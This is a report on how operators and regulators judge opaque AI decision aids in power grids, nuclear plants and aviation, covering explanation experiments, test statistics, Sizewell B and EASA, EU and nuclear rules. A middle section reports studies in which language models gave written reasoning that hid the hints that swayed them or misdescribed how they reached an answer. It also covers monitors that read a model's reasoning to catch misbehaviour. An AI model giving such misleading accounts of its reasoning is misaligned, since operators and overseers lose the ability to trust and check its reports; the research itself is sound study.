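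International regulators, plant owners and technologists have come to a similar view of explanations. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes workshops in which they considered an imaginary AI system for detecting anomalies in a plant's live data. They wanted the system to be as explainable as possible, but concluded that explainability would not be enough where the consequences for safety were higher. They suggested, among other things, having fixed rules or a physical model corroborate the output, much as the expert diagram did at the formaldehyde plant.

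### Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

In the best-known experiment on this question, published in 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues asked people to judge whether reviews were positive or negative and to answer questions from a law school admission test, with advice from a model about as accurate as they were. People did better with the advice. Adding explanations didn't improve their results more than showing them the model's confidence did, and it made them more likely to accept the model's answer whether it was right or wrong.

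More agreement is not always bad. Suppose that a model is wrong in 10% of cases, and that half of all mistaken rejections end in error. Without explanations, people reject half of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. With explanations they agree more, and reject only 35% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. In 100 cases, the errors are:

- without explanations: 10 × 0.5 + 90 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 14
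- with explanations: 10 × 0.65 + 90 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 11

Explanations that merely persuade can therefore raise average accuracy, and they will look successful in an experiment that reports only the average. But if accepting a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the explanations increase the total harm from 59 to 69.5 units. In control rooms, accepting a wrong answer is often the much more harmful error.

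Newer studies have found conditions in which explanations do help. In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with an AI that suggested the exit. When the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer much easier to check, people followed fewer wrong suggestions. When the maze was easy, explanations made little difference. The researchers interpreted this to mean that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from it. A route drawn through a maze is a good explanation because anyone can see whether it crosses a wall.

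Language models produce a different kind of explanation, and the results so far are less encouraging. In an experiment Sunnie Kim and colleagues reported in 2025, 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. Supporting explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, including the incorrect ones. They relied less on incorrect answers when the model also provided sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself.

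This favours tools such as NIVA that bring up the original record, as long as staff open it. It also suggests that removing visible inconsistencies from a model's explanations, without making its answers more accurate, may take away one of the few signs that people use to catch mistakes.

It is uncertain how far these findings apply to operators. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, notes that many experiments use lay people or paid online workers, who may put in little effort and do not represent the people who will use the systems. Operators have more knowledge for checking a machine's advice and more reason to check it, but they also have other work to do, and people in the engine-gauge experiments stopped checking when they had other tasks.

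The maze result suggests that explanations are likely to be most useful where a machine's advice is hard to check by other means. Grid operators have a simulator that predicts the effect of switching a line. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) reports that operators at RTE, the French grid operator, were already using such a tool to test their own ideas before acting on them. They can test a machine's idea in the same way, and reject it if the simulation shows an overload, without knowing how the machine came up with it. A diagnosis of a fault inside a reactor is usually harder to check.

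Marot and colleagues still worried that persuasive recommendations would lead operators to depend on the system and gradually lose their expertise, as Bainbridge had warned. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* proposes letting operators enter their own plan in GridOptions and compare it with the recommended ones. This would keep operators in practice, and although it would take longer, there is time for it because the tool works a day ahead. The paper also suggests an alert whenever the tool recommends an action that nobody has seen before, so that operators focus their checking on the cases where their experience helps least.

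### Are a language model's reasons the real ones?

The sensor scores in the leak example were at least accurate about the model, but a language model's explanation may not be, because the model produces it the same way it produces any other text.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this in 2025 with multiple-choice questions. They asked each question twice, the second time with a hint that pointed to a particular answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured it. When the hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the rest, the written reasoning supported the new answer on other grounds.

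Operators in a control room would give a model hints of this kind all the time. An operator might type, "I think pump B has failed. Do you agree?" The model may agree because the operator suggested it, and then list the temperature and flow readings that fit. To the operator this looks like a second opinion based on the evidence, but it partly repeats the operator's own guess. It would be safer to ask what is wrong without suggesting a cause.

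Another group at Anthropic, led by Jack Lindsey, examined the inner workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the rough size of the total while another worked out the last digit. The model answered correctly, but when asked how it had found the answer, it described the method children learn at school, adding the units and carrying the one, which is a valid method but not the one it had used.

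Other results are more reassuring. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, repeated the hint experiments with hints too complicated to use without working through them. The written reasoning almost always showed that the model had used the hint. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that a monitor detected misbehaviour much better when it could read a model's reasoning than when it saw only the model's actions and answers. They also reported that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor.

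These findings are compatible, because a model that needs many written steps to reach an answer must write out much of the reasoning that produces it, while a model that can answer without those steps can write any justification, whether or not it reflects how the model reached the answer. An operator should therefore give more weight to a worked calculation than to reasons given for a quick diagnosis. The tests covered models from 2025, so the percentages will not hold for current ones, and none used plant data.

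Engineers can partly avoid the problem by keeping the diagnosis separate from the wording. In a system that combines formal logic with a language model, as PRO-AID does, the logic can produce the diagnosis and record the steps that led to it. The language model then only has to put that record into readable sentences. The model may still make mistakes, but an operator or another program can check its text against the recorded steps.

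An unfaithful reason can still be useful. In the earlier example of the overheating power line, suppose the operator confirms the temperature on an independent sensor and knows that any line this hot must be disconnected. The operator then has good reason to disconnect it, even if the model reached its recommendation in some other way. This works only when the stated reason is sufficient by itself. Most diagnoses require weighing evidence for and against, and if a model lists four readings in favour and omits two against, the operator can check every listed reading without finding an error.

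### Asking the machine questions

Language models let operators question a machine about its output, as Michie and Johnston wanted, and this may be more useful than any explanation the designers chose in advance. One operator may want to know why the machine ruled out a clogged filter, while another may ask what should happen in the next five minutes if the machine is right.

A language model's answers are most trustworthy when it gets them from another source. Picault and Goubet (2026), in *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, propose connecting language models to the simulation programs that grid engineers already use. A trainee could ask what would happen if a certain line failed, and the model would run the simulation and report the result. The model might still set up the wrong case or misreport the outcome, but a program that engineers have tested would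 calculate the physics. Picault and Goubet hope this would also help newcomers whose senior colleagues are too busy to teach them. Halldale Group's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* reports that companies are also adding AI to nuclear training simulators.

Such conversations suit training and planning, when nobody is in a hurry, but in an emergency there may be no time for them. At the final rate of alarms at Milford Haven, ten more alarms would arrive in the 25 seconds it takes to read a 100-word answer at an ordinary speed. The formaldehyde experiments suggest the same, since the adviser helped least in the alarm flood even though it gave short instructions and required no typing.

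The questions operators ask also matter. Asking "Why do you think it is a leak?" invites more support for the leak, and the experiments on explanations suggest that this will mostly make people agree. If the operator instead asks "Which reading would be different if it were a blocked filter?", the answer can be checked on the panel. If the model names the tank level, and the level is steady, the operator has a reason to reject the leak diagnosis even if the model has misdescribed its own reasoning.

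## What must be shown before operators may rely on opaque software

Somebody, perhaps a regulator, the plant's safety committee or the maker's own engineers, has to approve a piece of software for the control room before an operator can question it. They have months to examine evidence that an operator on shift will never see. They might allow operators to rely on the software because operators can follow its output, because tests show that it is seldom wrong, or because other equipment limits the harm it can do. At the simulated formaldehyde plant, for example, the expert diagram limited harm by hiding any setting outside a safe range.

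Real approvals usually combine these grounds. Pilots obey ACAS X largely because of tests, although a mathematical proof covers part of its table. People disagree most about whether tests can ever make up for software that nobody can read.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that designers should build models people can read instead of attaching explanations to ones they cannot, known as "black boxes". She pointed out that an explanation that matched a black box in every case could replace it. Any simpler explanation must differ from the black box somewhere, and the user cannot tell where.

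Rudin also denied that readable models are necessarily less accurate. When the data consist of a modest number of meaningful measurements, many models often fit them about equally well, and some are likely to be readable. Pressures, temperatures and flows are data of this kind, so control rooms are a promising place for readable models. In Rudin's best-known example, three short rules about age, sex and past offences predicted new arrests about as well as a secret commercial score. Shapiro's readable chess rules were also as accurate as the unreadable ones. In *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), Rudin and David Carlson doubted that a high-stakes decision ever really needs a black box, and complained that most people who use machine learning never try to build anything else.

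One of Rudin's examples of the danger of opaque models is weaker than it looks. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google replaced the government's air quality index with an outside company's black-box model, which rated the air as good while people were finding ash on their cars. People noticed the error because of the ash, and would have noticed it whether or not anyone could read the model.

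In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One model produced readable rules, including a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often in the hospital records, because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used this rule to decide whom to send home could have killed people. The most accurate model was a neural network, but Rich Caruana, who had trained it, advised against using it because it had probably learned the same pattern, and perhaps others that nobody could see.

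An ordinary accuracy test would not have caught this mistake, because the test patients came from the same records. Similarly, a model trained on years of power-station data might learn that a certain alarm is harmless, when it did no harm only because operators always dealt with it at once.

### The case for tested accuracy

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, made the opposing case in 2019, also with examples from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have also used many treatments that were backed by a persuasive theory but turned out to be useless or harmful. London concluded that a careful trial is a better guide than an explanation of how the treatment works.

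*Explainable AI* (2026) mentions an extreme version of this argument, that a perfect model would need no explanation because it would never fail. This is true but does not help a regulator, who cannot recognise a perfect model from a finite number of tests. The paper calls for explanations to play a part in certification, for instance by showing whether a model respects the conservation laws of physics.

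London's side can reasonably reply that the researchers in the pneumonia case ran the wrong kind of test. A drug trial measures what happens to patients when doctors use the drug. A similar trial of the pneumonia model, in which doctors acted on its predictions, would have exposed the asthma rule. Nobody can run such a trial on real reactor accidents. Engineers have to use a simulator, which contains only the faults and physics its builders included, so the case for readable models is strongest where realistic trials are impossible.

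But people who can read a model may still miss its mistakes. In an experiment that Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published in 2021, people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see how a simple model worked were worse at noticing its serious errors, possibly because they had too much to look at. Researchers found the asthma rule because they had time to read the rules and knew some medicine. It is probably better to rely on engineers to find such errors before approval than on operators to find them during a shift.

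A defender of testing loses little by accepting Rudin's advice when a readable model is just as accurate as the black box. The choice is harder when the black box is more accurate. By the earlier calculation, a readable machine with twice the black box's error rate can still be safer if its operators catch enough of its mistakes, so a regulator would need to measure how often operators catch mistakes as well as how often the machine makes them.

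Liu and Xu (2025) argue in *Human-controllable AI* that people have meaningful control over an AI system only if they understand how it makes decisions and can intervene effectively. This is a reasonable condition for blaming an operator when the system goes wrong, but it is less convincing as a condition for using the system at all. A pilot who obeys a collision warning does not control how the computer generated it, and the people who designed and approved the computer are responsible for that output.

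### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a program fails in a share *p* of cases. The chance that it gets through *n* independent tests without a single failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than *p*, testers need enough clean tests that a program this bad would pass them all only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ≈ 3 / *p*.

Showing that software fails no more than once in 10,000 demands takes 29,956 tests without a failure, or about 30,000. If one test fails, the number rises to about 47,000, even if that failure was due to chance.

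| Claim, with 95% confidence | Failure-free evidence needed |
|---|---|
| At most 1 failure in 100 demands | 300 tests |
| At most 1 failure in 10,000 demands | 30,000 tests |
| At most 1 failure in a million hours | 3 million hours, or about 340 years |
| At most 1 failure in a billion hours | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |

The last row shows the level that aviation authorities generally expect for failures that could destroy an airliner. Nobody can demonstrate it just by running the system, because even a thousand copies running side by side would need 340 years. Engineers can therefore claim such a figure only by adding other evidence, such as a proof or an analysis of the design.

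By the same formula, a failure-free record supports a claim of at most one failure in about a third of the record's length. GE's customers had run its alarm software for three million hours before the 2003 blackout, which could at best have supported a claim of one failure in a million hours. The British flight-plan software had processed 15 million plans without failing, which is consistent with a true rate of one failure in five million.

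Both records also had to be representative, which is usually the harder condition to meet. A test of a reactor's shutdown software, for example, has to simulate a whole accident from normal running onwards, because the software's response may depend on earlier readings. The simulated accidents must also occur in roughly the proportions expected at the plant. Somebody must also know the right answer to every test, which is fairly easy when the program only has to shut the reactor down once the pressure passes a limit, but much harder when it has to diagnose a fault.

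John May's group at the University of Bristol developed statistical testing of this kind for the British nuclear industry. The university, promoting its own research, describes the result as a "scientifically defensible reliability estimate". But a research report on the website of Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), concludes that no single method is enough to estimate software reliability accurately.

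Random tests may also miss a small region where a model behaves badly. In aviation, the range of conditions in which a system is supposed to work is called its "operational design domain". According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), Europe's aviation regulator wants evidence that this range contains no safety gaps, and suggests dividing it into small boxes and checking each one. With six readings and ten ranges for each, there are a million boxes, which a computer can manage. With 12 readings there are a trillion, and testing each box once would take about 32 years at 1,000 tests a second. Even then, the model might go wrong at an untested point in a box.

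In addition to testing, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) therefore considers formal verification, the kind of mathematical proof that researchers applied to ACAS X. Such proofs can show that a neural network has certain properties, for instance that a small change in a reading will not reverse its advice. They had not yet shown that a network gives the intended advice at every point in a large grid of possible situations.

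### Why the evidence goes out of date

A test result applies to one version of a program under one set of conditions. Suppose a model has passed 30,000 tests, and its true failure rate is one in 10,000. The plant then replaces some pumps, and 1% of the situations the model meets are now unlike any in its tests. If it fails in 5% of those, its overall failure rate becomes

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0006,

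or six failures in 10,000. The model has not changed at all, but it now fails six times as often. An operator might not notice for years, because 9,994 outputs out of 10,000 would still be right.

Retraining a model changes the program itself. In conventional software, an engineer who alters one function can often show which others it affects. Retraining may adjust all of a model's numbers at once, and can make the model worse on old cases while improving it on new ones. Conventional changes can go wrong too. The 2021 rewrite of the British flight-plan software dropped the check that would have caught the Paris flight, but an engineer could have found the omission by comparing the two versions.

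Developers can repeat all 30,000 tests after retraining, but they may keep retraining until a version passes by luck. If every version fails on average once in 10,000 cases, each has a 5% chance of passing. After 20 versions, each with fresh tests, the chance that at least one has passed is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If developers reuse the same tests instead, they gradually fit the model to them. An approver therefore needs to know how many versions failed before the successful one, and should keep some tests that the developers have never seen.

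### Sizewell B

Sizewell B, a pressurised-water reactor in Suffolk that began producing power in 1995, was the first British reactor to rely on software for its main protection system, which shuts the reactor down and starts emergency cooling. The system has four channels that each check the plant's readings, and it acts if any two detect a problem. Like the backup for the British flight-plan computer, this arrangement protects against faulty hardware but not against a programming mistake in every copy of the software.

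The operator, Nuclear Electric, could not put the software into service without the nuclear inspectorate's consent. Hansard's *Sizewell B* records a minister telling Parliament that the inspectorate would withhold consent until the company had made an acceptable safety case. The primary system's reliability is usually quoted as one failure in 10,000 demands. By the rule above, demonstrating that would take about 30,000 simulated accidents without a failure.

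As well as relying on tests, Nuclear Electric had its engineers review the software, which the American company Westinghouse had supplied. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) covers a further examination of the finished program by static analysis, which means studying the code without running it, for instance by comparing mathematically what each part does with what its specification requires. Nuclear Electric's engineers also developed a way to show that the program stored in the chips matched the code they had studied. *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system* (Tooley and Stokes, 1992) describes the accompanying tests, which were planned for the second half of 1992 on representative equipment, using a test rig from Rolls-Royce and Associates.

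The reactor also has a secondary protection system that does not use computers. Hansard (1989) records that the primary system had to cover all faults, while the secondary covered only "the less unlikely faults". A calculation with invented figures shows why. Suppose the aim is that a fault should go unprotected no more than once in ten million years, and the primary system fails once in 10,000 demands.

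- A rare fault, expected once in 1,000 years, goes unprotected once in 1,000 × 10,000 = 10 million years. The primary system is enough.
- A common fault, expected once a year, goes unprotected once in 10,000 years. It needs a backup that fails no more than once in 1,000 demands.

Without the backup, the primary system would have to fail no more than once in ten million demands, which would take 30 million tests without a failure to show. Adding the backup would reduce this to 30,000 such tests of one system and 3,000 of the other.

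This saving depends on the two systems failing independently. If one primary failure in 100 has a cause that also disables the backup, common faults go unprotected about 11 times as often, or once in roughly 900,000 years. The cause could be a shared sensor or a mistaken belief about how the reactor behaves that engineers built into both systems. Building the backup from magnetic or electrical logic instead of a second computer removes shared software faults but not shared misunderstandings of the reactor.

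Operators at Sizewell B therefore could not understand the software in the time available, but the engineers who assessed it could. With a neural network this difference largely disappears, because the engineers cannot read it line by line either. The safety case then has to rely much more on tests and on equipment that limits the harm.

### The rules in December 2026

The table below compares four sets of rules and guidance. EASA is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, and the IAEA is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets safety standards for nuclear plants worldwide.

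| Rules or guidance | Understanding | Testing | Containment | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's guidance and proposal on AI | Users should be able to judge an output, if they have time | Across the whole declared operating range | Monitors, limits on critical uses and no learning in service | The aviation authority |
| EU AI Act, for critical infrastructure | Of the system's abilities and limits | To an appropriate level of accuracy | Users can override or stop the system | Mainly the provider |
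| US, UK and Canadian nuclear regulators | Mainly by engineers and assessors | As one part of the safety case | The main emphasis | The nuclear regulator |
| IAEA design standard | By independent experts | As part of development and assessment | A different kind of backup if reliability remains in doubt | The national regulator |

### Aviation

Aviation authorities have traditionally approved software by tracing it. Engineers link every requirement to the code that meets it, and every piece of code to a requirement. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains that this does not work for a learned model because nobody wrote its rules to meet a requirement. A network that has stopped learning will normally give the same output for the same input, although the paper describes neural networks, unlike conventional software, as non-deterministic. Engineers still lack a way to trace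 that output back to a requirement. EUROCAE, a European standards body, has been working on a dedicated standard, ED-324, with a target of December 2026.

EASA's guidance for learned models separates what engineers and investigators need to know from what users need to know during operation. In a concept paper of March 2024, EASA listed numbered objectives for both. Those for users include:

- Explanations should be clear and unambiguous (EXP-11).
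- The person receiving an explanation should be able to use it to assess whether the decision or action is appropriate (EXP-12).
- The designer should decide when to provide explanations, given how urgent the situation is (EXP-15), and let users ask for more detail (EXP-16).
- The explanation should be valid (EXP-17).

EXP-12 is close to Michie's demand that people should be able to refute a machine. But EASA does not apply it in time-critical situations, where it sees "no need or benefit" in giving the user an explanation in real time. EASA also counts what users learn about the system in training as a "latent" explanation that they can draw on later. Such an explanation could have helped the pilot at Überlingen who needed to remember that TCAS gives the two aircraft opposite orders.

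EASA's guidance also includes the more doubtful suggestion that users who trust a system may accept less detailed explanations, while those with little trust may want more. If designers follow this, the people most likely to accept a wrong output will get the least help in spotting it. The Patriot crews of 2003, for example, trusted their system a great deal. It would be safer to base the amount of detail on how reliable the system is in the given situation.

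Some of the objectives are also easier to check than others. For EXP-12, an authority could give pilots a mix of right and wrong outputs and count how many of each they reject, but EASA only lists things an explanation might contain and sets no pass mark. For EXP-17, the 2024 paper suggests no method, which is a serious gap because a language model's explanation can contain reasons that played no part in producing its output.

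Several other objectives do not require the user to follow the model's reasoning. The system should monitor whether its inputs are within the range it was designed for (EXP-05), estimate its confidence in each output (EXP-04), and warn users of unsafe operating conditions in time to act (EXP-19). It should also record enough data for investigators to reconstruct what it did. An authority can test most of this directly by feeding the system readings outside its range and seeing whether it raises a warning.

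The amount of explanation EASA expects depends on the machine's authority. An aid that improves an existing display only has to meet the normal rules for cockpit design. EASA expects explanations from a system that recommends a diversion airport or shares the work with the pilot. It expects no operational explanations from a fully autonomous system with no user to receive them. Engineering evidence and containment alone would then have to justify relying on the most powerful systems.

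On 10 November 2025 EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that they aim to support systems that are "both technically reliable and operationally understandable". Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that EASA would at first limit how critical a function AI may perform, and would not let certified systems keep learning in service. Developers would retrain a model offline, put each update through a controlled change process and monitor its performance in use. This deals with the worst problems of changing models and changing conditions, provided the monitoring can detect rare failures, since a failure that occurs one time in 10,000 might not appear at an airline for a long time.

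The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that black boxes whose processing people cannot understand or track are unsuitable for safety-critical use, and that AI must meet the same standards as any other aircraft system. These two demands could conflict, because existing standards do not always require the user to understand the logic. Regulators already accept ACAS X, although no pilot can follow its table during an encounter.

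None of this was binding law by September 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that comments on the proposal had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal, still to come at that point, will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft of its next concept paper, which extends the guidance to systems that run with the user far away or absent.

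EASA (2026) also told a conference of aviation authorities that tools may need no formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies their output, but that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. Authorities will have to be strict about what counts as verification. An engineer verifies a result by recalculating it with another method, but a controller who looks at a suggestion and presses "accept" probably has not verified it.

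### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, treats "AI safety components in critical infrastructures" as high-risk, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The text of the Act covers safety components in the supply of electricity, gas, heating and water, and in road traffic and critical digital infrastructure. A learned model that protects a power grid from overload would probably count, but one that only looks for cheaper ways to route the power may not. Aviation has its own rules, and EASA wrote its proposal to bring the Act's requirements into them, according to EASA's summary.

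Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The systems must come with instructions that state their accuracy and known limits. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, override or stop it, and stay aware of automation bias.

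Neither article clearly requires that operators be told why the system produced a particular output. Article 86 gives people affected by some AI decisions a right to an explanation, but it excludes critical infrastructure. So the provider of an opaque model could perhaps comply, as long as its users know how reliable it is, when it is unsuitable and how to turn it off. Article 15 also requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, but does not give a figure.

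For critical infrastructure, the Act generally lets the provider assess its own compliance and keep the documents for the authorities. An inspector can check in minutes whether the stop button works, but checking whether operators are aware of automation bias is much harder. A training certificate would prove very little, and the authorities would learn more from a simulator session that includes some wrong outputs.

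These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The amending law took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products, such as lifts. A system already on the market before the relevant date can be largely exempt from the requirements until its design changes significantly. Control rooms keep equipment for decades, so some opaque software could stay outside the Act for a long time.

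### Nuclear power

The American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators published joint, non-binding advice on AI in September 2024. It sorts uses of AI by how much harm a failure could cause and how independently the AI acts. Engineers have no accepted way to calculate how often an AI component will fail, so the regulators emphasize designing the rest of the system to keep the plant safe when one does. They still want tests and human oversight.

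This follows from how these regulators already treat ordinary software. Since the 1990s the NRC has asked applicants to consider a software fault that disables all the identical channels of a protection system at once, and to show that the plant could cope. Britain's ONR wants evidence that the makers built the software well and that somebody else has examined the finished product. For the EPR, a French reactor design, ONR had the designers justify the reliability of the protection systems, separately and in combination. The independent checks included statistical testing and static analysis, much as at Sizewell B.

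ONR later assessed a Chinese design whose designers had themselves found significant shortfalls in how the makers had developed the main software platform. ONR accepted the designers' programme to correct these. It also found that a secondary, hardware-based protection system was different enough from the first. The inspectors could therefore tolerate some doubt about the software at that stage, though they still expected the designers to correct the shortfalls.

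The IAEA's design standard for nuclear plants, SSR-2/1, has similar requirements. Experts independent of the designers and suppliers must assess computer-based safety equipment. If nobody can demonstrate with high confidence that the equipment is as reliable as necessary, the plant must have a different means of performing the same function. The IAEA does not license reactors, so each country's regulator is responsible for enforcing these requirements.

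These rules are all easier to apply to a protection system than to an adviser. If a learned model recommends an action and the operator is the only safeguard against a bad recommendation, the operator is the backup. Regulators could then ask for the operator's failure rate, as they do for the secondary system. In the experiment by Skitka and colleagues, students with a computer aid missed 41% of the events it failed to report. A backup that fails 41% of the time reduces accidents by a factor of about 2.4, compared with 1,000 for the backup in the Sizewell example. Trained operators may do much better than those students, but a safety case that depends on them should include their failure rate as measured in the simulator.
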